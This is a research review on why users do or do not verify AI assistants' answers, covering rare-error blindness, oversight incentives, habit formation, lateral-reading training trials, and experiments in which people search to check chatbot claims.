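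In the closest test with written claims, *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation* (Orchinik, 2024) randomly assigned people to a feed of mostly true or mostly false news headlines. They made more mistakes, and made them faster, on whichever type was less common. People who had seen many true headlines were more likely to believe the next false one, and these expectations carried over into new settings. If AI users behave the same way, dozens of correct answers about opening hours could make them less wary of an answer about a drug dose. Participants weren't checking sources, so the experiment shows how rarity affects doubt but not how it affects checking.

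The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but these bursts also caused more false alarms. Higher stakes help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people were better at finding rare targets that earned a larger reward, but rarity still influenced them more than reward did.

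This problem should affect a support check less when the user is looking for something definite. If "27%" is not in the paper, a text search for it finds nothing, no matter how many earlier figures were right. The rarity of errors is more likely to matter when the user has to judge whether a summary overstates a real finding, because that takes careful reading and a reader who expects no errors may stop too soon.

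### What changes as assistants improve

A better assistant lowers p, the chance that an answer is wrong, so fewer checks are worth making. Whether fewer errors get through depends on how much users cut back on checking. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) express the share of answers with an uncaught error as p(1 − q), where q is the chance that the person catches an error. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and its user catches 80% of the errors, leaving uncaught errors in 2% of answers. If the error rate falls to 4% and the user stops checking, that share doubles to 4%. If the error rate falls to 1%, fewer errors get through than before even if the user checks nothing.

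The first outcome can happen in practice. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI help of varying quality for judging résumés. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and made worse decisions than those with the poorer AI.

Employers can pay people to stay alert, but this becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more accurate. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, as Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in a straight line with accuracy, the amount needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. If errors fall from 10% to 1%, the pay must rise roughly tenfold. No payment rule based only on accuracy avoids this growth entirely.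 Their solution is to plant known errors among the tasks and pay a bonus for catching them, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI fails by itself.

Ordinary users have no employer to plant errors for them to find, so their only reward for checking is the loss they avoid. On average, that loss shrinks as the error rate falls. When errors are rare, users can reasonably stop checking a restaurant's hours. Checking a medication dose is still worth the effort at error rates far below 5%, but users will make hundreds of checks that find nothing for each one that finds an error.

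Skill may also fade. *The Institutional Window* (2026) analyses a model of professionals who learn from an AI system's failures and forget at a steady rate. To keep their skill constant, they must handle a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases themselves, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the speed of learning and γ is the speed of forgetting. If we assume that learning is ten times as fast as forgetting, that share is 50% at a 10% failure rate and 91% at a 1% failure rate. The problem is smaller if people also learn from checking correct answers, which seems likely for source checks because opening a sound paper gives them practice in finding information in papers.

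### Turning a check into a habit

Working out whether each claim deserves a check takes effort, and for small decisions it may take more effort than the check itself. A habit avoids that effort. Psychologists define a habit as an act that has become automatic through repetition in a consistent context, such as flossing after brushing without deciding to.

In *Time to Form a Habit*, Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants and found that habits usually take longer to form than the popular figure of 21 days. Two of the studies reported medians of 59 and 66 days, and individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In the study with the 59-day median, only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit. Daily stretching took an average of 106 days to become a habit when done in the morning and 154 when done in the evening. More than half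 of the 20 studies had a high risk of bias, and most relied on people's own ratings of how automatic the behaviour felt.

None of these studies concerned checking information, and AI use lacks some of the conditions that help habits form. People floss at a fixed time and place, but questions for an assistant come up at any hour and on any subject. *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* found that a stable context helps. In the same experiment, gains were steep at first and later levelled off. One advantage for frequent users is that they may get more chances to practise in a day than a flosser gets in a week.

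Checks are also rarely enjoyable. Most source checks only confirm that the answer was fine, which is a weak reward for the effort and may make the habit harder to form. In *(How) Does Affect Influence the Formation of Habits in Exercise?*, people who felt better during exercise classes later found going more automatic, while the number of classes they attended made no clear difference. They attended only seven on average, so the study provides little evidence about long repetition.

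These findings favour rules like Illingworth's, where the cue is a number and so looks the same whatever the topic. "Check anything important" is harder to turn into a habit because the user must first decide what is important. The rule about numbers will lead users to make some checks that aren't worth the effort according to the calculation, but this is tolerable when each takes two minutes.

However, only part of a check can become automatic. Singh and colleagues mention that exercise research distinguishes the habit of starting an activity from the habit of carrying it out. A user could open sources out of habit and then skim them without thinking, particularly after a long run of correct answers. Looking for the exact figure or sentence gives the user a definite task once the page is open.

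## Trials that teach people to check sources

A rule such as "open the source for every number" only helps people who know how to find a source and what to look for in it. Researchers have run many trials that teach these skills, but nearly all used websites and news stories, so their results may not fully apply to AI answers. The trials of lateral reading grew out of a small study of professional fact-checkers.

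### How fact-checkers, historians and students judged websites

Wineburg and McGrew gave the same tasks to ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with PhDs and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. They included historians because much of a historian's job is asking who wrote a document and why. Participants worked on live websites, could search the internet freely and described their thoughts aloud while the researchers recorded their screens.

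In the first of the three tasks the paper reports, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members, split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

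The second task was to evaluate minimumwage.com, a self-described project of the Employment Policies Institute, a "nonprofit research organization". Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, was behind both. Participants had five minutes, and those who had not reached the institute by then got a hint and up to three more minutes. In the third task, they had five minutes to find out who had paid for a lawsuit against teacher tenure in California. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

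| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time before leaving the College's first page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds (two never left) | 100 seconds (nine never left) |
| Average score for judging the College (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Found the firm behind minimumwage.com | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time to find it, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
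| Average time to find Welch's name | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Average score for the answer about Welch (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

All ten fact-checkers rated the Academy more reliable than the College. Half of the historians wavered between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College, often because of its layout, its official-sounding name or the lack of advertisements. Wineburg and McGrew attributed the fact-checkers' success to looking up an unfamiliar organisation before reading what it had written.

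One fact-checker spent six seconds on the minimumwage.com article before looking for the institute behind it. She searched for the institute's name, skipped the first four results and opened a page that called it a front group. She then did a support check, following that page's citation to a radio report and searching the text for the institute's name to confirm the claim. The whole investigation took a little over two minutes.

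Lateral reading did not save time on every task. Students were the quickest to find Welch's name, but 15 of the 25 either never found it or relied only on questionable sites. Fact-checkers took longer because they read through the search results before clicking on any, and then confirmed the name in a second source.

Seven of the ten historians treated the reference list under the College's article as a reason to trust it, and two said that every entry was an academic or professional journal. In fact, four of the ten entries were an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and an advocacy group. This is relevant to AI answers because they often come with links.

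Leaving the page did not always help. One historian searched for minimumwage.com as two words and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Another spent nearly three minutes on a court document that never mentioned Welch. Outside reports are usually the quickest way to find out who is behind something.

The fact-checkers had advantages besides their technique. They knew the reputation and politics of many outlets, and they could lose their jobs over errors. The first two tasks also favored people who found out who was behind a website, which is what fact-checkers do first. The study therefore could not show whether other people would do as well after learning the same methods.

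### Lessons in schools and colleges

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg and colleagues later tested lessons in lateral reading across an urban school district. They chose at random which groups of students took the lessons, and those students became significantly better at judging the credibility of online content. This is the strongest design of the three main classroom trials, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the taught classes were keener or more able from the start.

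Brodsky and colleagues studied a first-year civics course at an open-admissions public university. Four instructors each taught at least one class with fact-checking lessons and at least one with the usual material. In total, 136 students took the fact-checking classes and 94 took the usual ones. The fact-checking classes spent six sessions on the method and had three homework assignments. Before and after, all the students judged four pieces of online content, such as a photograph of supposedly mutated flowers near the Fukushima nuclear plant. To earn full marks on a problem, a student had to consult an outside source and reach the right conclusion.

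Before the lessons, only 7% of students earned full marks on any problem. Afterwards, 61% of the taught students earned full marks on at least one. On average, they earned full marks on 1.07 problems out of four, compared with 0.03 in the control group. The lessons helped, but the typical taught student still failed to check most items successfully.

Success also depended on the type of problem. Of the taught students, 43.7% earned full marks on news stories that might be fake, but 14.2% did so on material from campaign and industry groups, such as a mining association's video about coal. One likely reason is that somebody else had already investigated the news stories. For example, a student who looked up a story about a child's skull in an alleged sex-trafficking bunker found that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated it "false". Fact-checking sites will not have investigated a finding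 that an AI assistant invents for one user.

The students' own accounts of their checking were unreliable. Before the lessons, they reported using lateral reading between "sometimes" and "often", but hardly any did so successfully in the test. After the lessons, taught students who earned full marks on at least one problem did not report more lateral reading than those who earned full marks on none. Self-ratings are therefore weak evidence in other trials too. In *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* (2022), for example, people who took the MediaWise for Seniors course rated themselves higher on all six skills afterwards, while the control group's ratings stayed the same.

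The students who attempted more homework in the civics course did better on the final test. Practice may have helped, but Brodsky and colleagues point out that diligent students may also have attended more classes or written fuller answers.

In another paper called *Lateral reading*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) moved the teaching entirely online. They added four weekly one-hour modules to a college nutrition course, with videos, exercises and screen recordings that showed how to evaluate a site. In one test question, the 87 students had to say whether a website that disputed the scientific consensus on climate change was a trustworthy source. They were told they could open a new tab and search. The number of students who looked at another site rose from three before the modules to 67 afterwards.

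Of the 67 students who left the page, only 36 correctly questioned the site's credibility. The other 31 either trusted the site or rejected it for an irrelevant reason. Looking elsewhere had become common, but many students still could not make good use of what they found.

The modules also reduced the number of students who took links or citations as a sign of trustworthiness, from 21 to seven. This change would help with AI answers if it carried over. The students had practised on nutrition websites but were tested on social and political issues, so they were able to apply the method to new subjects.

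This trial had no comparison group of untaught students, and some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. Average scores rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13, but students who took the two versions of the test in one order gained nearly twice as much as those who took them in the other. Still, a difference in difficulty between the versions can't easily explain the jump from three students to 67.

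### What the meta-analysis found

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 64 controlled studies with 17,120 participants. Each study tried to teach people to judge the credibility of sources. The interventions lasted from five minutes to months, with a median of 90 minutes.

Each result is expressed as Hedges' g, the gap between the taught and untaught groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). The overall effect was g = 0.42, so if untaught people averaged 50 points on a test with a standard deviation of 20, taught people would average about 58. If scores follow a bell curve, the average taught person would score higher than about 66% of untaught people.

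The 95% confidence interval for this average runs from 0.35 to 0.49, so the average itself is fairly precise. The prediction interval is much wider, from −0.33 to 1.17. It estimates where the effect in another study of the same general kind would fall 95% of the time. The published figures allow a rough reconstruction:

0.42 ± 1.97 × √(0.14 + 0.04²) ≈ −0.32 to 1.16

Here 0.14 is the variance in the true effects, and 0.04 is the standard error of the average. More studies would reduce the standard error, but they would not remove the real differences between lessons, students and tests that produce the variance. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 13% of them would be below zero. A school that picked one of these programmes at random would probably help its students, but would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of no benefit or some harm.

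Lateral reading had the largest average effect (0.55) of the four approaches that Fendt and colleagues compared, followed by historical thinking (0.42), sourcing (0.41) and multiple document literacy (0.35). Sourcing means asking who produced a document, when and for what purpose. Multiple document literacy means comparing and combining the content of several texts.

However, the evidence that lateral reading is better is weak. Its advantage over the other three combined had a p-value of 0.093, which meets the researchers' 10% threshold but not the usual 5% one. The prediction interval for lateral reading's own effect, from −0.34 to 1.44, includes negative values.

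Effects also varied by type of outcome, averaging 0.51 for how people search but only 0.29 for how accurately they judge credibility. Similarly, most of Breakstone and colleagues' students left the climate website, but many still reached the wrong verdict.

Longer lateral reading courses tended to have larger effects, by about 0.10 for each additional 100 minutes. Teaching on the open internet had a larger effect (0.55) than teaching without digital technology (0.38). These comparisons are between different studies, so the courses may also have differed in other ways. Most AI users are no longer in a classroom, but only five of the 64 studies took place outside schools and universities, with an average effect of 0.31.

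Studies with positive results are also more likely to be published. Fendt and colleagues consider this bias unlikely overall, though one correction for it reduced the effect to 0.36. Another of their tests estimated that about 16% of all the results researchers had obtained would be statistically significant, compared with 51% of those in the sample. A gap like this usually suggests that some unsuccessful results are missing.

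The meta-analysis also excluded lessons that taught people only to check claims. These lessons matter more for AI answers, because users learn little about whether a particular sentence is true by looking up the assistant. The average of 0.42 therefore measures how well people learn to investigate sources. AI users would need to apply that skill to the sources an answer cites or the ones they find themselves.

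### Surface cues and outside sources

*Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* compared five short interventions in an online randomised experiment with 1,336 people. Some gave general warnings about misinformation or advice on correcting other people's posts. Others taught people to verify news, either from cues in the content, such as unusual formatting, or by consulting outside sources through methods such as lateral reading and reverse image search.

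Lessons about surface cues made people more skeptical of true and false news alike. In signal detection terms, they mainly shifted the criterion, so people flagged stories more readily. Lessons about outside sources improved sensitivity, raising trust in true news and reducing belief in false news.

All five interventions improved people's knowledge of digital literacy, even those that did little to improve discernment. A quiz about misinformation would therefore have understated the differences between the lessons. People taught to consult outside sources also used verification skills more than the control group did.

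Surface cues are probably even less useful for AI answers, because fabricated sentences usually look the same as accurate ones. Teaching people the warning signs of a suspicious answer could easily leave them doubting everything the assistant writes.

*Brief and Effective* (Lorko, Čavojová and Šrol, 2026) tested short media literacy tips on a representative sample of Slovak adults. The tips significantly improved participants' ability to tell true from false news stories about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine.

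The largest recent trial, reported in *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), also compared two ways of using outside sources. Researchers randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults to groups. One group learned lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones. Another learned to search for information about specific claims, which is closer to what a user of an AI assistant needs.

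Both kinds of lesson produced small improvements in discernment, though some were too small to distinguish from zero. Lateral reading mostly reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for claims increased trust in trustworthy ones. AI users need to do both, because rejecting correct answers is also a mistake. The researchers found no sign that the lessons backfired, which is somewhat reassuring because Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues have found that searching for information about a false story can increase belief in it.

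The meta-analysis's average effect of 0.42 may overstate what a programme for the general public would achieve. It comes mostly from pupils and students, many of whom had several hours of teaching, while a public programme would have to reach people who are not taking a course. The effects in Germany were small even when measured immediately.

### How long the training lasts

Two weeks later, the German trial no longer found a clear difference in discernment between the taught groups and the control group. Discernment had improved in all the groups, so the people taught to check sources had not simply forgotten everything. The control group may have improved through practice with the test, or the follow-up items may have been easier.

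In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), researchers trained people to recognise AI-generated images. After two weeks, the control group's accuracy had not changed significantly. The trained groups were still more accurate than the control group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The effect of the training may have faded, or the remaining benefit may have been too small for the trial to detect. The training did not make people worse at recognising real images, either at first or after two weeks.

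Such results may occur because the lessons are too complicated to remember. In *Rhyme or reason* (2026) (unrelated to the similarly titled poetry paper), Dobber and colleagues designed a rule that people could easily recall and carry out. They based it on protection motivation theory, which holds that people act against a threat if they take it seriously and believe they can do something about it.

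People who learned the rule told true from false content better than both the control group and people who received traditional media literacy teaching, but only immediately after the lesson. A memorable rule may still be worth teaching because it takes less time, but this trial gives no reason to expect its effect to last longer.

The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, describes similar limits in health education. One review of school programmes that teach teenagers to assess health claims found mostly short-term benefits. Another screened 1,117 articles for studies of community programmes that improve health literacy and found only seven that met its criteria.

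The longer courses may do better, but the college trials did not follow students long enough to tell. Brodsky and colleagues gave their final test in week 10, soon after the last practice sessions in weeks 7 and 8. They call for research on whether the gains persist and whether students use the method outside class. Fendt and colleagues suggest that very short interventions look almost as effective as longer ones partly because researchers often test people immediately afterward.

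These results fit the research on habits, in which health behaviours typically took around two months of repetition to become automatic. A single lesson can teach a method, but it gives people almost no practice in daily life. Even the civics course, with six sessions and three assignments, offered far fewer repetitions than two months of daily practice would.

### Training people to check AI answers

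Very few trials have taught people to check AI answers and then recorded whether they did. The main trials above used websites, news or images, and Caulfield's SIFT for AI is still untested. Any claim that lessons in lateral reading help people catch AI fabrications is therefore largely an inference.

This training probably helps people somewhat in catching AI fabrications. The civics students learned to look for trusted coverage of a claim and to find its original source, which are essentially an independent search and a support check. Breakstone and colleagues' students applied what they had learned about nutrition websites to a climate website. The German lesson on searching for claims did not depend on knowing who had made them, so people could use the same method on a sentence from an AI assistant.

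Other differences could make the lessons less effective. A student who checks a doubtful website often finds news reports about its backers, but someone who checks an invented finding attributed to a real paper has to open the paper and understand it. Source lessons give little practice in that kind of reading. A person could become very good at identifying front groups and still miss an exaggerated claim in an accurate-looking summary of a journal article.

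Test questions also contain far more bad material than most AI users encounter. In one credibility test that Fendt and colleagues describe, three of the six sources were untrustworthy. Students who expect half the items to be bad have a strong reason to investigate each one. An AI user may see dozens of correct answers in a row, and people tend to miss rare problems more often than common ones.

A convincing trial would have to reproduce those conditions. Researchers could give trained and untrained people the same assistant, make most of its answers correct and plant a few different kinds of errors, such as an invented reference and a real paper with a made-up result. They would then record who opened a source without being told to, who found the errors and who wrongly rejected correct answers. Repeating the test after two or three months would show whether the training had produced a lasting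 habit.

### Does checking depend on willpower?

Even good lessons may fail, because people who know how to check a claim may still skip the check when they are tired, in a hurry or happy with the answer. For this reason, *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), an article in the library journal *In the Library with the Lead Pipe*, calls for a new direction in media literacy teaching.

Some trial evidence supports this objection. The civics students answered 74% of general media literacy questions correctly before their lessons, and those who later earned full marks on a problem had started with no more of this knowledge than those who earned none. Brodsky and colleagues also cite research by Donovan and Rapp in which adults rarely searched for information even after the researchers told them they could.

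The trials may even hide the problem, because a test supplies much of the motivation that people lack at home. Students taking a test have instructions to judge whether something is trustworthy, time to do it and sometimes a reminder that they can search. The 67 students who left the climate website showed that they could read laterally when asked to judge a source, but nobody knows how many of them did so when they later read about a topic such as a diet on their own.

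The main reply is that a good method makes checking take less willpower. Fendt and colleagues note that lateral reading involves less reading than the other approaches, that experienced users can arguably check a source in a minute, and that one successful intervention took only 15 minutes. The professional fact-checkers often finished sooner than people who studied the original page closely. If people skip checks because of the effort, as the maze experiments suggested, teaching them a quicker method should lead to more checking. In the German trial, behavioural measures suggested that both taught groups searched for more information.

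A second reply is that checking takes less willpower once it becomes a habit. This is plausible, but the training trials have not tested it. Testing it would require following people for months and recording whether they check sources without being asked. Some researchers instead put prompts on the search page, so that checking relies less on memory and motivation.

The first reply is more convincing for websites than for AI answers. Looking up an unfamiliar organisation may take a minute, but Illingworth estimates that tracing a figure to its source takes two to ten minutes, and one answer may contain several figures. Better teaching can make each check quicker, but users will still need a reason to start checking.

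## Experiments in which people search for themselves

A user who has a reason to check an answer will often type the claim into a search engine. Several experiments have measured what people believe after searching. Some used answers written by AI systems, which makes them closer to everyday AI use than the classroom trials. Searching helped when good pages about the claim were easy to find, but when they weren't, it sometimes left people more convinced of an error.

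### Searching for common misconceptions

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested searching with 560 American adults in *Catch Me if You Search*. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum, designed to elicit popular misconceptions from AI models. They had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write true answers, answers with a small but important error, and answers with a major error. Each participant rated three answers of each kind from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate").

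The researchers randomly divided people into three groups. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question, which the researchers had saved in advance. The third group ran a Google search for each question and uploaded a screenshot of the results.

| Average accuracy rating | No search results | Three supplied results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
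| True answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Gap between true answers and minor errors | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Gap between true answers and major errors | 0.97 | 1.34 | 1.53 |

Both kinds of results lowered belief in wrong answers by similar amounts, but only people's own searches raised belief in true answers. Searching for themselves therefore made people better at telling true answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

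Even after searching, they leaned towards believing minor errors, rating them 3.42 on average, above the middle of the scale. Across the three groups, people who enjoy difficult thinking were better at spotting major errors but no better at spotting minor ones.

Searching probably worked as well as it did because the answers were online. In both groups, about 91% of the result sets contained at least one right answer, though only two-thirds of the uploaded screenshots were usable. Many websites explain what happens to swallowed gum, but hardly any would discuss a finding that an assistant had just invented, such as the 27% memory gain, so a search for it is much less likely to turn up a correction.

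It is less clear why people's own searches raised belief in true answers when the supplied results did not. The two groups saw results of about the same relevance and accuracy. Skill in wording queries can't explain it either, because the search box already contained a query and people left it unchanged 97% of the time. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may be suspicious of an AI system that presents evidence in its own favour, but they call for research to replicate the finding.

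People who searched were also more confident in their ratings of true answers (4.32 out of 5) than people who saw no results (3.91), but they were not clearly more confident about wrong answers. Both groups that saw search results rated the AI system lower overall, which may make companies less willing to show search results.

Six of the nine answers contained an error, so people had far more reason to be wary than they do in daily life. The third group also had to search. The experiment therefore shows how searching can help people who do it, but not how many would choose to search.

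### When a search makes an error more convincing

Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, used a more realistic error rate. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 30 yes-or-no questions about Alzheimer's disease, and it got two wrong. Fifteen young adults with computing backgrounds judged the answers from their own knowledge, then judged them again alongside ten Google results that they could open.

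With the search results, people accepted an average of 21.7 of the 28 right answers, up from 19.6 without them. They also accepted about 1.5 of the two wrong answers, up from one, although this change narrowly missed statistical significance. Overall, they judged about 74% of the answers correctly with the results and 69% without. People seem to have become worse at catching errors even though their overall score rose, so that score alone is a misleading measure of whether searching helped.

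One of the wrong answers stated that tremor is common in Alzheimer's disease. The search results mentioned tremor as a symptom of Parkinson's disease but did not spell out the difference between the two diseases, and only three participants rejected the answer after seeing them. Errors like this are generally hard to catch by searching because pages about a disease describe the symptoms it causes and seldom list the ones it doesn't, so a reader has to notice that the symptom is missing.

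Fifteen people and two wrong answers are too few to establish how often searching backfires. Everyone also judged the answers before seeing the search results, and the researchers counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection, so part of the change may come from undecided people making up their minds. People who opened more links accepted fewer wrong answers, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

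Much larger experiments on news articles found a similar problem. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) describes five studies run in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. The researchers gave participants popular recent articles and asked some participants to look for evidence online before judging whether the main claim was true. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles.

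In the first study, people told to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In the second, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to "true". Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated one true changed their answer to "false or misleading". The effect was about as large for articles that were three to five months old, which fact-checkers had had more time to respond to, and for articles about COVID-19.

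Searching also raised belief in true articles. In the two studies that compared separate groups, belief rose slightly more for true articles than for false ones. People mainly became readier to believe articles of either kind, which signal detection theory calls a shift in criterion. In the three studies where the same people judged an article twice, belief rose about seven points for false articles and between two and five for true ones, so discernment probably fell. One reason may be that most people already believed the true articles from mainstream sources, which left less room for belief to rise.

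The fifth study, which found the largest effect on false articles (10.7 points), also recorded people's Google results. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites. Among people who saw only very reliable sites, belief was about the same as in the group that did not search. Reliable results seem to have prevented the increase in belief, but they did not help people reject the articles. This comparison is not fully experimental, since people's own queries affected which results they saw.

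Several things limit how far these findings apply to AI answers. In the fifth study, 62% of the search group and 20% of the others dropped out, although those who finished were similar in age, education and other measured respects. The fact-checkers often disagreed, and the effect was weaker for articles that most of them considered false. AI errors such as wrong dates or made-up quotations are usually more clear-cut.

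The type of fabrication also affects what a search finds. False news stories often have copies and imitations that appear to confirm them. Similarly, when an assistant repeats an error from the web, such as Google's story about bees powering computers, a search can lead back to the original error. If the assistant made up the claim, a search is more likely to find nothing or something only loosely related, and the user has to treat the lack of confirmation as a warning sign.

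Students showed a milder version of this imbalance in an experiment described in *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023). They judged six news items before and after searching, and searching helped them confirm true items more than it helped them refute false ones.

### Who searches when checking is optional

In these experiments the researchers decided who would search, but in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) left that decision to their 199 participants. The participants answered six multiple-choice questions on subjects such as geography, law and biology. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 and links to sources. The researchers planted wrong answers to three of the questions, chosen at random. One wrong answer named the malaria mosquito as the single man-eating animal responsible for the most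 deaths. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress.

Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened Google results, or use any other website or AI system. They earned a small bonus for accuracy. A browser extension recorded the address of every page they opened during the task, so the results did not depend on people remembering or admitting what they had done.

The records show that most people opened non-AI websites either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63 people). Only 54 did so for some questions and not others. Thirteen percent of the total consulted nothing and did not even send the chatbot a message.

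Whether people checked depended heavily on the person and hardly at all on the question. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sites. One participant who used ChatGPT throughout the day wrote, "I kind of blindly trust it". People were more likely to open non-AI sites when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but not when the chatbot's answer was wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also found that people in its baseline condition did not search the web significantly more when the AI was wrong.

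Judging a question too hard for the chatbot helped people reject its wrong answers, but it also led them to reject right ones. This is a problem for anyone who plans to check only suspicious answers.

### Why visiting more websites did not help

People who opened more non-AI pages were not clearly more likely to answer correctly. The chatbot's first answer mattered far more. The odds of a participant choosing the right option were about eight times as high when that answer was right, after allowing for the other factors the researchers measured. Part of that difference comes from people who never checked.

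Yazan and colleagues think anchoring may explain this. People saw the chatbot's answer first, so it became the starting point for everything they read afterwards. When asked how they decided what to trust, participants most often mentioned agreement between sources. But someone who begins with an answer and stops at the first page that agrees with it can easily confirm a mistake.

The biodiversity question shows how this could happen. The chatbot told some participants that Venezuela has the second-highest plant biodiversity in South America, after Brazil. More recent figures put Colombia second, but Wikipedia's page on megadiverse countries listed Venezuela above Colombia. A participant who opened that page first would have found a well-known source that supported the wrong answer.

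Anchoring remains a plausible explanation that the experiment did not test. Researchers could test it by having some people search before they see the chatbot's answer and others search afterward.

The unusually hard questions may explain the result just as well. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that AI systems had previously failed, but newer models could answer most of them. The researchers kept one and wrote five others on which sources conflict or a small condition changes the answer. For each planted error, they used the most common misleading answer in the search results, so an ordinary search was quite likely to support the error. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, nine out of ten sets of search results contained the right answer.

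The findings therefore show that opening more pages is not enough when those pages disagree, but they don't show that web searches are useless for everyday questions. The study also used only six questions, and most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install a tracking extension. Those who stayed may not be typical, and some may have searched in another browser.

### People who consulted other AI sources

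People who tended to consult other AI sources, such as a second chatbot or Google's AI summaries, were more accurate. Someone whose use of these sources was one standard deviation above average had about a third higher odds of answering correctly. This correlation doesn't establish that checking with a second AI improves accuracy, because people chose whether to do it, and those who did may have been more motivated or better at comparing answers.

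People were also no more accurate than usual on questions where they consulted more AI sources than they usually did, which makes it doubtful that the extra sources supplied the right answers. However, people may have consulted more sources when a question was hard, which would hide a real benefit.

The association was also clear only when the chatbot's first answer was right. When that answer was wrong, the number of other AI sources people consulted had no clear relationship with accuracy. The extra sources may have mostly reassured people about correct answers. The extension recorded only which pages people opened, not their contents, so its data don't show whether a second system found better evidence or repeated the same error.

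People who were more familiar with AI terms such as "token" and "hallucination" were no more likely to check, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at judging what they found.

Some participants in the experiment, chosen at random, got a warm version of the chatbot that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one. Warmth had no clear effect on how often people checked or on their accuracy, and only seven people mentioned it when explaining their decisions.

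This effect needs to be replicated, because it was one of many results in the study and the statistical evidence for it was only moderate. In Pak and colleagues' quiz, a polite chatbot made students slightly *more* reluctant to accept its answers. Politeness and enthusiasm are not quite the same, but the two studies together don't support a simple rule about friendly assistants.

### How a query can go wrong

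Many failed searches begin with a query that repeats the claim. In Aslett and colleagues' fifth study, about 9% of queries were an article's exact headline or web address. For false articles, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. Some of those results were the original article, but a large gap remained after the researchers removed it.

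A single word in a query could affect whether the search returned unreliable sites. One misleading article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the queries that included "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". Reliable outlets had little reason to use the full phrase, so searching for it mainly led to pages that shared the article's view.

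In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues reanalysed 765 queries about misleading articles from the same study. People who were misled by an article used more of its headline in their queries and kept doing so in later ones. Those who recognised it as misleading started with less of the headline and used even less as they went on. They also ran slightly more queries, averaging 1.82 compared with 1.53.

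The equivalent mistake with AI answers is to paste the assistant's sentence into the search box. No experiment has tested this directly, but it should cause problems for the same reason. If the assistant took an error from the web, a search for its wording may return the pages that contain the error.

A query can also be one-sided without copying anything. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, randomly assigned people to search Google for the health benefits of caffeine, its health risks, or both. Afterwards, participants rated caffeine on a seven-point scale, with higher numbers being more favourable. The average was 5.06 for those who searched for benefits, 3.51 for those who searched for risks, and 4.43 for those who searched for both. All of them may have read accurate pages, but their queries determined which evidence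 they saw.

When Leung and Urminsky asked participants to choose a food or drink they were unsure about, participants tended to write search queries that matched what they already believed. People don't usually do this on purpose, and only 8% said they had wanted to confirm their beliefs. An assistant's answer could influence a user's queries in a similar way by giving them a belief to start from.

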